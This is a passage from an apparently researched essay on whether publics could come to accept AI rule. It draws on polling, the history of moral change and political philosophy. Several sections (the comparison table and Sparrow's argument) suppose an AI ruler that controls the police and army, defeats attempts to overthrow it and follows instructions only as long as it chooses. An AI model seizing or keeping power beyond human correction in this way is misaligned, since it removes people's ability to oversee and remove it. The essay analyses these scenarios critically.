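By 2015 most Americans already supported same-sex marriage. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, although most Americans thought abortion should be legal. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (2023), Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed people before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak, and after the final ruling.

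After the ruling, people's estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion rose by about two percentage points, even though the court had moved the other way. Clark and colleagues think that people were responding to extensive coverage of the opposition. Personal opinions on whether abortion was moral did not change significantly, but opinions of the court changed far more. Between the start of the study and the ruling, its perceived legitimacy fell by about 11 points among Democrats and rose by 7 or 8 among Republicans.

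A law that gave power to an AI system despite majority opposition would resemble *Dobbs* more than the marriage ruling. Protests would show opponents how many others agreed with them, which is what a hidden majority needs in Kuran's model. The parliament that passed the law might also lose some of its legitimacy, which an AI ruler that took office legally would depend on.

#### Making the best of it

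People may still come to favour a change once it takes effect. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three studies. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began favoured it more than people surveyed just before. In Ontario, 248 smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where it was going to be banned, such as parks and restaurant patios. Those asked again after the ban began gave lower estimates than before, while those asked again before it began did not. The first group may have persuaded themselves that they were losing less.

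In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinions of Donald Trump before and after he became president in January 2017. Their opinions were more favourable on average in the days after his inauguration, even among those who thought he had performed badly at it. Laurin attributes these changes to rationalisation, in which people look for the good side of something they feel stuck with. She concludes that polls about a proposal overestimate the opposition it will face once it takes effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018).

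The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* used Laurin's work to predict that drivers would come to see New York's planned toll for entering central Manhattan at least slightly more favorably. The toll began in January 2025, so the prediction can now be tested. The table shows the results of Siena College's polls of voters across New York State (NY1, 2025; Siena College, 2025).

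| Poll | For the toll | Against the toll |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, before it began | 29% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 33% | 40% |
| May 2025 | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 | 37% | 44% |

Opposition to the New York toll fell by about ten points within months, then partly recovered. Some of the fall may come from a change in the poll's wording. In March, the pollsters told voters that the governor said the toll was working and that President Trump, who is unpopular in New York, called it an unfair tax. Drivers could also see whether traffic had improved, so some may have changed their minds for good reasons. The prediction was still roughly right, although more voters continued to oppose the toll than to support it.

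An AI government would probably get a similar benefit, so current polls may overstate the opposition it would face in its first weeks. The benefit might be larger if nobody could remove the machine, because people rationalise what they feel unable to escape. But thinking slightly better of a bottle ban falls well short of believing that a government is rightful. Trump's approval ratings also fell during his first year, so an early improvement may not last.

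### Contact and habit

People often become less prejudiced against a group when they get to know its members. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) and found that people with more contact were less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21. The link is modest, and may exist partly because less prejudiced people are more willing to mix.

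In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed only experiments that assigned contact between groups at random and measured its effects at least a day later. They found just 27. Contact usually reduced prejudice, but it reduced racial and ethnic prejudice much less than other kinds. None of them tested its effect on racial prejudice among adults over 25.

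The kind of contact matters too. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that contact reduces prejudice most when people have equal status, work together towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. Many white families in the segregated South saw their Black cooks and nannies every day, but not as equals, and went on supporting segregation. The hostile early years of school desegregation didn't meet Allport's conditions either.

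The effects of good experiences may also fail to spread beyond the people involved. In *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Six months later, those from mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims, but they were no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. Liking a chatbot may likewise do little to increase support for AI rule, as König's survey suggested.

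#### Does using AI make people trust it?

Familiarity alone does not seem to make people trust AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes growing use of AI in Americans' work and personal lives. But when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025, it found trends similar to those in its 2022 survey, and 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to half in 2025.

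Much the same has happened in other countries. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, compares survey results from 17 countries with the team's own results from before ChatGPT's release. People were using AI more, but they trusted it less and were more worried about it.

National averages can hide opposite changes in different people. Users may have come to trust AI more while everyone else became more afraid of it. Frequent users do tend to trust AI more, but people who trust it are also more likely to start using it. Learning how AI works may even reduce its appeal. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. A better test would be to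 give randomly chosen people a good AI system for a year and then ask them how much authority AI should have.

Even that test would have a weakness, because a chatbot's users are in charge. They make requests, ignore advice they dislike and close the window when they like, so they learn little about what it would be like to obey a machine. Living under an AI tax office or an AI arbiter for a long time would be much more relevant experience, and the Norwegian tax return suggests that people can get used to such systems when they work well.

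Habit does not require trust, however. People may follow a system's decisions because checking them takes effort, and after a few years they may no longer know how to manage without it. They would then obey the machine without necessarily believing that it had a right to decide.

### Who would campaign for it?

Cohort replacement and habit can change a majority's mind without a campaign. Rationalisation can too, but only after somebody has put the change into effect. A threshold cascade needs people who will go first, and a tipping point like the one in Centola and colleagues' game needs a minority that refuses to give up. The movements for democracy and racial equality had many such people, including the Chartists in Britain and the Black Americans who organised boycotts and marches for years while most white Americans disapproved.

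AI rule currently has very few committed advocates who could start a cascade. Some, such as Goertzel and Bartlett, have written essays. Victor Miller ran for mayor, and Japan's Path to Rebirth has an AI leader but no seats. No large party, union or church campaigns to give AI systems the final say over the law. A larger movement could still appear, particularly if an AI system governed a town well.

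Technology companies, and governments that want to save money, are much better organised. They mostly promote AI as a tool for officials, not a replacement for them. But they could give AI more authority one job at a time, from tax returns to benefits to minor lawsuits, without ever asking the public to support AI rule. Each step would depend on people getting used to the previous one and making the best of the next. This could produce obedience, and perhaps some stated support. It would be a poor way to convince people that machines had a right to govern, because nobody would have made the case to them.

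## How far can past moral change predict future change?

People who expect the public to accept AI rule usually cite past changes in opinion, such as those on votes for women or interracial marriage, rather than a theory of how opinion changes. People remember those cases because they succeeded. Hardly anyone can name a proposal that most of the public rejected in 1900 and still rejects, because few people write histories of failed proposals.

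People are also bad at remembering how opinion has changed. Two studies in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (Mastroianni and Dana, 2022) suggest that Americans do not know how much attitudes have shifted on contentious issues, or even which side is winning.

### Counting the failures

Suppose a historian found all 200 proposals that four-fifths of a country's public once rejected, and the public later accepted 30 of them. (These numbers are invented.) The base rate, meaning the share that succeeded, is 15%. A friend can name only ten of the 200, and nine of those succeeded, because successes are more famous. Judging from those ten, the friend would give a rejected proposal a 90% chance of later acceptance, which is six times the base rate.

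If all we know about a new proposal is that four-fifths of people reject it, 15% is the best estimate of its chances. Usually we know more. Suppose 24 of the 30 successes had an organised movement that campaigned for them for decades, compared with 34 of the 170 failures. That is 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Bayes' rule gives the chance of acceptance (A) for a proposal that has such a movement (M):

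P(A given M) = P(M given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(M given A) × P(A) + P(M given not A) × P(not A)]

= 0.8 × 0.15 ÷ (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.12 ÷ 0.29, or about 41%.

Counting gives the same answer. The public accepted 24 of the 58 proposals that had a movement, or about 41%, but only 6 of the 142 that didn't, or about 4%. So having a movement makes a large difference, though even a proposal with one is more likely to fail than to succeed.

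A feature raises the estimate only if it is more common among successes than among failures. If critics ridiculed nine-tenths of the successes and nine-tenths of the failures, for example, knowing that a proposal was ridiculed would leave the estimate at 15%. The argument that "most people reject AI rule, but most people once rejected interracial marriage too" has the same weakness, because a majority rejected each of the 200 proposals. To raise the estimate, a supporter has to find a feature that AI rule shares with the successes and that most of the failures lacked. Finding one requires studying the failures as well as the successes.

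Nobody has compiled the historian's list, and it would be hard to agree on what belongs in it. Votes for women could count as one success or as more than a hundred, one for each country. The successes in separate countries would not be independent, because countries copied one another. The true base rate could be well above or below 15%.

### Gallup's moral issues list

It helps to use a list that someone drew up before knowing the results. Since 2001 Gallup has regularly asked Americans whether they consider various practices morally acceptable or morally wrong. The May 2026 list had 20 practices, 16 of which Gallup has asked about since the early 2000s.

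In 11 of the 20 cases, more people called the practice wrong than acceptable when Gallup first asked. The table shows what happened to opinion on those 11. Most of the figures come from the year-by-year results in Gallup (2024) and from Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. A few of the 2026 figures come from the Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets*.

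| Practice | Wrong, first reading | Acceptable, first reading | Acceptable, highest | Acceptable, 2026 unless marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a baby outside marriage | 50% | 45% (2002) | 70% | 58% |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 53% | 40% (2001) | 71% | 62% |
| Abortion | 45% | 42% (2001) | 54% | 49% |
| Changing one's gender | 51% | 46% (2021) | 46% | 38% |
| Sex between teenagers | 63% | 32% (2013) | 46% | 35% |
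| Cloning animals | 63% | 31% (2001) | 40% | 27% |
| Pornography | 66% | 30% (2011) | 43% | 35% (2025) |
| Suicide | 78% | 13% (2001) | 22% | 22% (2024) |
| Cloning humans | 88% | 7% (2001) | 16% | 9% |
| Married people having an affair | 89% | 7% (2001) | 12% | 7% |
| Polygamy | 92% | 7% (2003) | 23% | 19% |

In three of the 11 cases, more people now call the practice acceptable than wrong. Most Americans still call the other eight wrong. Initial acceptance seems to matter a great deal. All three practices that gained acceptance began with at least 40% of people calling them acceptable, and none of the seven that began at 32% or lower has come close to a lasting majority. Eleven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that heavily rejected practices usually become accepted within a generation.

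Human cloning is the most useful comparison on the list because it is a new technology, not an old habit. According to Gallup, acceptance rose from 7% to 16% by 2018, then fell back to 9%. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Gallup had suggested polygamy and human cloning could be the next attitudes to change, since acceptance of both had doubled since 2003, to about 16% and 15%. Eleven years later, acceptance of polygamy had risen three points, while acceptance of cloning had fallen six. Part of the earlier rise in acceptance of polygamy may also have come from new wording, since it went from 7% to 11% in the year Gallup changed its description from one husband with several wives to a married person with several spouses.

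Americans have become less accepting of some practices. The share who thought medical testing on animals acceptable fell from 65% in 2001 to 45% in 2026, when slightly more called it wrong. Acceptance of the death penalty fell from 63% to 52%. An animal rights campaigner would count the change in views on animal testing as a success. This is a further problem for calculating a base rate, because the number of successes depends on which side of each issue counts as the proposal.

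Acceptance of several practices has also fallen recently. Between May 2025 and May 2026, it fell by six to nine points for birth control, having a baby outside marriage, gambling, sex between teenagers and cloning animals. Each poll has only about 1,000 participants, so chance may explain some of a one-year drop. It is less likely to explain the longer declines since 2022, from 76% to 65% for sex between unmarried people and from 71% to 62% for gay or lesbian relations. Support for same-sex marriage is down six points from its peak, Gallup reports. Americans remain more permissive on most of these issues than they were 25 years ago, but a forecast that extended the 2001 to 2022 trend would already be wrong by a wide margin.

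Twenty-five years is a short time for this kind of change. Interracial marriage took almost 40 years to win majority approval in Gallup's polls, so it would have appeared as a failure on a list covering only the first 25. Nearly all of the change in opinion on euthanasia happened before the list began. The share of Americans who would let doctors end the life of an incurable patient who asks for it rose from 37% in 1947 to 75% in April 1996, and has since stayed at around 70%.

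The list also covers only one country, and Gallup presumably chose issues that Americans were already arguing about. It leaves out ideas so unpopular that nobody campaigns for them, so the share of successes may be too high. Almost all the items concern private conduct or medicine, and none is about who should govern.

### Changes that stalled or went into reverse

Some well-known campaigns for change failed, or succeeded and then collapsed. The four below show that change can fail even when conditions look favourable. They cannot show how often it fails, because a collection of failures is as selective as a collection of successes.

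#### Rule by engineers

The closest precedent for AI rule may be the American Technocracy movement. In 1932, with nearly a quarter of American workers unemployed, a self-described engineer named Howard Scott and several colleagues at Columbia University formed the Committee on Technocracy. They argued that modern machines could give everyone a comfortable life, but that businessmen and politicians wasted most of this capacity, so engineers should run the economy instead. Scott wanted to replace money with certificates for a fixed amount of energy, and to price goods by the energy needed to make them. He thought no political method of making decisions, including democracy, was adequate for a technologically advanced society.

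For a few months the idea was a sensation. The *New York Times* ran more than 100 articles that mentioned it between December 1932 and February 1933. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* says that none of its rivals caused such a commotion so quickly. But reporters began to question Scott's account of his career, and in January 1933 he gave a rambling speech on national radio, full of numbers he could not support. A leading council of engineers called the movement a pseudo-scientific hoax. The committee broke up. Scott's own organisation carried on for years, with grey uniforms and a special salute, but never came close to gaining power.

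Some historians think Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal made Technocracy unnecessary by offering help without abolishing politics. William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), blames the technocrats for never working out how to gain power. Both explanations are relevant to AI rule. Like supporters of AI rule, the technocrats argued that their system would produce better results. Elected governments were visibly failing at the time, but voters still chose the New Deal, which was less drastic.

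The comparison has limits. Scott was a poor advocate for rule by experts, and nobody had seen engineers run a country well. The case for an AI system with a good record in smaller jobs would be stronger. The technocrats' belief in expertise also did spread, since governments hired far more experts over the following decades, but those experts gave advice and handled delegated work rather than ruling. Most people in today's polls want AI to stay in roughly that role.

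#### Eugenics

In the early twentieth century, prominent scientists and politicians on both the left and the right supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who has children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, about 30 other states followed, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. In a 1937 poll by *Fortune*, around two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising people the magazine called mental defectives. Doctors eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws.

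A trend in moral opinion can reverse, as support for eugenics did. By 1930, many American states had adopted compulsory sterilisation, which had once seemed shocking, and the science of the day appeared to support it. An educated person could then have used the argument from moral change to predict that objectors would come round in time. The crimes of Nazi Germany later did much to discredit eugenics, although some American states continued the sterilisations into the 1970s.

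#### Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol in January 1920, after a campaign lasting generations. The campaigners had put the ban in the Constitution, where it should have been very hard to remove, and 46 of the 48 states ratified it. Drinking fell sharply at first, then partly recovered as smugglers and gangs took over the trade. By the early 1930s the government also badly needed the tax revenue from legal alcohol. Americans repealed the ban in December 1933, the only time they have repealed a constitutional amendment.

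People had almost 14 years to get used to Prohibition, and many liked it less the longer they lived with it. Laurin's studies found that people make the best of a new rule in its first days, but Prohibition suggests that this early response may matter little once the drawbacks become obvious. It also suggests that a determined movement can change the law without winning lasting public acceptance.

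#### Genetically modified food

Farmers began growing genetically modified crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no good evidence that food from these crops was riskier to eat than other food. But when Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries in 2019 and 2020, 48% of people in the typical country thought genetically modified food was unsafe and 13% thought it was safe. Many European governments still forbid farmers to grow genetically modified crops.

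Many people who oppose a technology would not change their minds if shown evidence that it was safe. In a 2016 study, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64% of the Americans they surveyed opposed genetically modified food. Of those opponents, 71% said they would want to ban it however large the benefits and however small the risks. Similarly, most Global Dialogues participants said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate.

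Yet Americans regularly eat genetically modified food, because most of the maize and soya that American farmers grow is modified and few shoppers check. Widespread disapproval and widespread use have coexisted for a generation. A supporter of AI rule might find that somewhat encouraging, but only if acceptance means going along with something. The case is discouraging as a forecast of what people will say they believe, because decades of familiarity and expert agreement did not produce a majority in favour.

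### Does moral change have a direction?

Philosophers disagree about whether moral change tends to go in one direction. If it does, a forecaster could do better than a base rate by asking whether a proposal lies in that direction.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend the idea of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They focus on inclusion, by which they mean treating more people, and some animals, as beings whose interests matter. In their view, evolution left humans able to be either tribal or inclusive, depending on their surroundings. People who feel safe from violence, disease and hostile outsiders can widen their sympathies, and people who feel threatened narrow them again. On this account, moral progress is possible and can be explained, but it is not inevitable.

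If the theory is right, inclusion should grow in countries that become safer and richer, and shrink after a war or an epidemic. The theory is about whose interests count, so it implies little about AI rule, which is a proposal about who decides. It might be more useful for predicting whether people will come to care about the welfare of AI systems, but someone could care a great deal about a machine's welfare without wanting to obey it.

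In *The Silence of Animals* (2013) and other books, John Gray argues that scientific knowledge accumulates but gains in ethics and politics do not, since any generation can lose what the last one won. He has often cited the return of torture as an official practice of democratic governments after 2001. The recent decline of democracy in many countries also fits his view, as does the possibility that the abolition of slavery depended on luck. If he is right, past moral improvements predict almost nothing about future ones, and even a public that accepted AI rule might later stop accepting it.

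Gray's examples show that moral gains can be lost, but not that losing them is as likely as keeping them. American approval of interracial marriage, for instance, rose for six decades without a serious reversal. Sceptics have a harder argument to answer, which is that people judge the past by their current moral views, so history will seem to lead towards those views whatever they are. Historians in 2150 may describe today's objections to AI rule as a prejudice that people outgrew if the public has accepted it, or today's enthusiasts as the technocrats of their time if the public has rejected it. Neither description would help predict which will happen.

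#### A forecast that researchers could check

A group of Swedish researchers has proposed a testable theory of the direction in which moral opinion changes. According to the theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, whereas arguments about authority, loyalty and purity mostly persuade conservatives. The side of an issue that can make better use of the first kind has what the researchers call an argument advantage, and opinion should drift towards that side over time. To measure the advantage, they ask people which arguments someone could use for each side. People give much the same answers whichever side they are on.

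In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson used these scores to forecast the results of a large American survey before its organisers released the data. They predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the 60 questions they could check. Extending past trends was right for 60%, and guessing would be right for about half. Their forecasts of the size of the changes were much less accurate, explaining only 13% of the variation.

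Sudden events caused many of the errors. Between the two surveys, a police officer murdered George Floyd, and a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Opinions on policing, the treatment of Black Americans and free speech for extremists moved in ways that could not be predicted from the theory. Without the 14 questions on those subjects, the forecasts got the direction of change right for 76% of the remaining questions, but the researchers decided to exclude the 14 only after seeing the results.

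The theory also has some success outside the United States. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared argument advantages with changes in opinion on 33 issues, using surveys from 94 societies. The correlation was 0.63, which is strong for this kind of research. The theory failed most clearly on immigrants' rights. Fairness arguments strongly favour giving immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for doing so fell. Perhaps people set such arguments aside when they feel threatened, as Buchanan and Powell would expect.

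An argument advantage should therefore shift an estimate, though only moderately. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI rule, though doing so would take little more than an online survey. The advantage could easily be close to zero. Supporters can say that a machine would make fewer harmful mistakes and treat similar cases alike, but opponents can appeal to liberty by saying that people have a right to govern themselves. They don't have to rely mostly on tradition and religion, as opponents of same-sex marriage did. If each side has good arguments of the widely persuasive kind, the theory gives no reason to expect a drift towards acceptance.

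The same study suggests how fast opinion could move if it did drift that way. Of the 33 issues, attitudes to homosexuality changed fastest. The ratio of people who thought it could be justified to people who thought it could not grew by a factor of about 1.9 each decade. If support for AI rule grew at that rate, it would take about 50 years to reach a majority, starting from the 3.7% of Global Dialogues participants who would most like an AI system to decide for their community. It would take about ten years starting from the third who did not say that AI should never make the rules, but many of those people were probably undecided and not in favour. The forecast depends more on which survey answer counts as acceptance than on anything known about how moral views change.

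## Does the comparison with democracy and racial equality hold?

The strong form of the argument from moral change works only if AI rule resembles democracy and racial equality. The table compares them with the strongest form of AI rule, in which the AI system has final authority over law.

| | Democracy | Racial equality | AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains a say? | Adults who had no vote | People whose race had kept them out | The AI system, and perhaps whoever sets its aims |
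| Who loses a say? | Nobody entirely, though rulers and property owners lose their monopoly | Nobody, though the dominant group loses its privileges | Everyone else |
| Who campaigned for it? | Many of the people without a vote, with some allies | Many of the people it would benefit, with some allies | A few writers and candidates |
| What false belief did it correct? | That workers and women were unfit to vote | That some races were inferior | Possibly that only people can govern well |
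| Can people reverse it? | Yes, by vote or by force | Yes, by repealing laws | Perhaps not, if the AI system controls the police and army |

Supporters of AI rule have their strongest case on the question about false beliefs. Opponents of wider voting rights badly underestimated working men and women, and people who think no machine could write a fair law may be making a similar mistake. But when people realised that women could vote as sensibly as men, they lost a reason for excluding women, and nobody concluded that only women should vote. If a machine turned out to govern well, people would likewise lose a reason for keeping it out of government, but that wouldn't justify letting it govern alone.

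### A share of power, or none

The biggest difference is in who gains and loses a say. It can be turned into an argument that history counts against AI rule:

1. Democracy and racial equality gave more people a share of power.
2. People accepted both largely because they increasingly objected to some people ruling others without giving them a say.
3. AI rule would leave nobody with a say.
4. Therefore, if this objection keeps spreading, people will become less willing to accept AI rule.

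If the argument works, someone who cites votes for women in support of AI rule has picked an example that points the other way.

The argument's second step is its weakest, because fear, party advantage, war and prosperity also helped democracy win acceptance, and prosperity, at least, could do the same for an AI government.

A supporter could also argue that AI rule would complete the movement towards equality. In a democracy, ministers and judges still give orders to other people, and rich donors have more influence than cleaners. Under an AI ruler, no person would outrank any other. The argument is serious because many people who wanted the vote also wanted recognition as equals.

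The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Rost applies this to a superintelligent ruler and points out that citizens might not be able to tell whether it treated them equally, even if it did. They could see that nobody had a vote, but not whether the machine favoured one region or religion. The people who built it and chose its aims would also have had far more influence than everyone else, at least at the start.

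A majority that voted for AI rule would also be giving up its own vote, which earlier majorities, such as the Swiss men who gave women the vote in 1971, did not have to do. This is a better reason to expect resistance than the argument about a historical trend, because it doesn't depend on why people accepted democracy.

A voter might still reasonably give up her vote in exchange for better hospitals, since one vote almost never decides an election in a country of 40 million voters. But if everyone did this, they would lose the power to remove a bad government, which is worth much more to each of them than a single vote.

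### Do people increasingly want to run their own lives?

The best evidence that people increasingly object to imposed authority comes from Christian Welzel, a political scientist and former president of the World Values Survey Association, which runs surveys in about a hundred countries. In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel (2021) argues that people who become richer, better educated and better informed learn to plan their own lives, and then no longer want to be told what to think and do. Most people form these values when young and keep them, so the values spread as younger generations replace older ones.

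Welzel calls them emancipative values and measures them on a scale from 0 to 1, with three questions on each of four subjects:

- **Equality:** whether women should have the same access as men to education, jobs and politics.
- **Autonomy:** whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience.
- **Choice:** whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are acceptable.
- **Voice:** whether people should have free speech and more say in national, local and workplace affairs.

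Scores have risen a long way in many countries. According to Welzel's *Freedom Rising* (2013), Sweden's score rose from 0.41 in the early 1980s to 0.75 in the mid-2000s, and the United States' from 0.34 to 0.51. Among countries with at least three surveys, scores changed by more than 0.05 in 42, and rose in 41 of those. The exception was China, where the score fell from 0.43 to 0.34.

Emancipative values seem to make people less willing to accept rule by the wise. According to Welzel, governments in many countries teach that true democracy means obeying wise rulers who act in the people's interest, and more than half of the people surveyed worldwide associate democracy with obedience. That view is less common where emancipative values are stronger. Support for strong leaders who ignore parliaments and elections has grown in established Western democracies, but not among people who hold these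 values strongly. If people see an AI ruler as another wise ruler, fewer and fewer of them are likely to support it.

However, most of the index is about private life. The political scientist Roberto Foa and his colleagues asked why attitudes to abortion, divorce or women's rights should predict a change of government. A woman may want the freedom to divorce and still be happy for a machine to set her taxes. In eleven rich countries, the score for voice, the part of the index most relevant to AI rule, rose by 0.12, while the score for choice rose by 0.19.

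Even that smaller rise is uncertain. Hoffmann-Lange (2024), in *The global development of value orientations, political support and democracy*, tested Welzel's claims with surveys from 89 countries and found the voice and autonomy measures too unreliable to use. The choice score rose much more in long-established democracies than elsewhere. Over about three decades, the preference for democracy over autocracy and military rule weakened in five of seven world regions and grew slightly only in the West. Among people living in the same kind of country, a person's choice score also made little difference to that preference.

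Researchers also disagree about whether the values or democracy come first. In *Democracy by Demand*, Dahlum and Knutsen (2017) studied a closely related set of values and found that these neither helped countries become democratic nor helped them stay democratic, but that experience of democracy seemed to strengthen the values. This makes Welzel's work less useful to opponents of AI rule, because if people learn to want a say in government by having one, a generation that grew up under an AI government might not miss having a say.

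People who want control over their own lives can also want a forceful government. Ipsos' *Support for populist ideas remains strong* (2025) reports that 47% of people across 31 countries thought their country needed a strong leader who breaks the rules.

None of these surveys asked about AI rule, but Welzel's scores from the mid-2000s can be compared with IE University's 2021 results on giving seats in parliament to an algorithm. Eight countries have both figures, if we use West Germany's score for Germany. The correlation is about −0.67, meaning that countries with stronger emancipative values tended to be less keen on the algorithm. Without China, which had the lowest score and the most support, the correlation weakens to about −0.32, and with only seven countries that could easily be chance. Spain and Britain had almost identical scores, yet the share of people who supported the idea was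 more than twice as high in Spain.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, who said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer. Yet the group of countries with the most religious and traditional values was the most favourable to AI, though not especially optimistic about science. In the most secular and emancipative group, opinions of AI depended most strongly on opinions of science. People there might therefore welcome AI as progress but still refuse to obey it.

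Welzel's trend gives a modest reason to expect lasting resistance in rich, long-established democracies, but much less reason to expect it in China or in countries whose people have rarely been able to vote a government out.

### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would have good reason to refuse AI rule even if the machine always treated them well. He uses a theory of freedom developed by the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit.

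Pettit thinks a person is free only if nobody dominates her. He says that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions, even if they never do interfere. For example, a slave whose master is kind and never interferes can do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him, and he had better keep his master in a good mood. On a more common view, this slave is free because nobody stops him from doing what he wants.

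A democratic government also interferes with people, for example by taxing them. Pettit thinks this need not be domination if citizens can challenge the government's decisions and force it to listen.

Sparrow takes his example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who reportedly said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. A pet with a kind owner may have a comfortable life, but it can roam the house only while the owner allows it. Sparrow concludes that a superintelligent AI that loved humanity would still be humanity's master, because only its own wishes would stop it from harming us.

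Sparrow agrees that people can use AI as a tool that asks them what they want and carries out their decisions. But citizens' final check on a human government is their ability to overthrow it, and he thinks a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt, so it would follow instructions only for as long as it chose to.

A machine that could never be motivated to act against people's interests is a harder case. Sparrow admits that it tests the limits of Pettit's idea of freedom, since it is strange to call someone who cannot mistreat you a master. He doubts that anyone could build such a constraint into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct it if its model of people's interests turned out to be slightly wrong.

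Sparrow's argument applies to a machine that people cannot switch off. An AI arbiter that parliament could replace would not dominate anyone in the same way. The argument also shows, at most, that people *should* refuse a kind AI master. To predict that they *will*, an objector needs evidence that ordinary people care about unchecked power even when it does them no harm. There is a little such evidence. Wuttke and colleagues found that even people who had read only about AI's benefits felt a loss of control.

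There is also evidence against it. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses Pettit's theory to argue that AI systems already subject their users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, both as individuals and as citizens. If that is right, a great many people are dominated by these systems every day and keep using them.

### Rule by those who know best

A supporter of AI rule could reply that Pettit's kind of freedom is worth giving up for a wise enough ruler. Plato made this case for guardianship in *The Republic*. His guardians study and gain experience until about age 50, and only then rule. They own no land or houses, so that they have little to gain from abusing their power.

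Plato relied on a false story, rather than the guardians' merits, to get people to accept them. Socrates, the main speaker in the *Republic*, suggests telling everyone that the gods put gold in the people fit to rule and iron or bronze in the farmers and craftsmen. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first citizens would ever believe this but thinks their descendants might, so Plato was in effect relying on cohort replacement.

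#### Mill's exception

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave one of the best arguments against a good despot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a ruler who saw everything and managed the whole country well. Mill argued that the people would become passive, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs if their thoughts changed nothing. The argument applies almost unchanged to an AI ruler, and it would be stronger if the machine were more competent.

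Yet Mill made an exception for people he called "barbarians". In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern them, provided it aimed to improve them and succeeded. He had worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, which ruled much of India without its people's consent, and he thought Indians were not ready to govern themselves.

As a member of Parliament in 1867, Mill proposed giving women the vote on the same terms as men. But he trusted the British claim to be more competent than Indians, even though the British benefited from making it. The British decided when Indians would be ready to govern themselves, and would lose an empire if they said yes. Cave's history of intelligence shows that colonisers often justified their rule by claiming superior competence.

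Anyone who says humanity is not yet fit to govern itself and needs a machine to look after it for a while should have to explain who will decide when that period ends. Goertzel did set a time limit for his AI Nanny. His supporters could fairly add that the British were wrong to think Indians unfit to govern themselves, whereas a machine might really govern better than people do, and people could test whether it did.

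#### What would a guardian have to know?

The American political scientist Robert Dahl examined that possibility for human guardians in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He accepted that experts know more than most people and that following their advice is often sensible. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to operate, but she chose the surgeon and can refuse the operation. Guardianship means giving up that final control over every public question.

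Dahl thought that a guardian would need to know what is good for people, want to bring it about, and know how. Technical experts have some of the know-how, but it doesn't settle what to aim for. In his example, a physicist can say what a nuclear bomb would do, but is no better than anyone else at judging whether to risk a small war to make a large one less likely. He also thought that adults usually understand their own interests better than a ruler does, and that a ruler with no one to answer to would be tempted to neglect those interests.

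Some of these objections are weaker against a machine, which could be expert in every field at once and might not seek money or status. Rost notes that a superintelligence might appear to have the knowledge Dahl thought no human guardian could have, so we have to ask whether his argument depended on human weakness.

People can check whether a machine forecasts inflation well by waiting a year, but waiting won't settle whether it is right to accept more inflation in return for lower unemployment, because they disagree about what would count as right. Even a ruler with the right answer would need some further claim to authority. A doctor may be right about what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing best makes someone the boss.

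The theory of authority most favourable to AI rule probably comes from another philosopher, Joseph Raz. He thought an authority was legitimate if following its orders helped people do what they already had good reason to do. On this view, people would not need to understand how a machine reached its decisions, as long as it had a good record. But Rost points out that they would still need to judge that record for themselves. They could probably do this for an AI tax office, but perhaps not for a superintelligence that was remaking the whole economy, so Raz's theory supports AI rule less as the machines become more powerful.

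### Judges and central bankers

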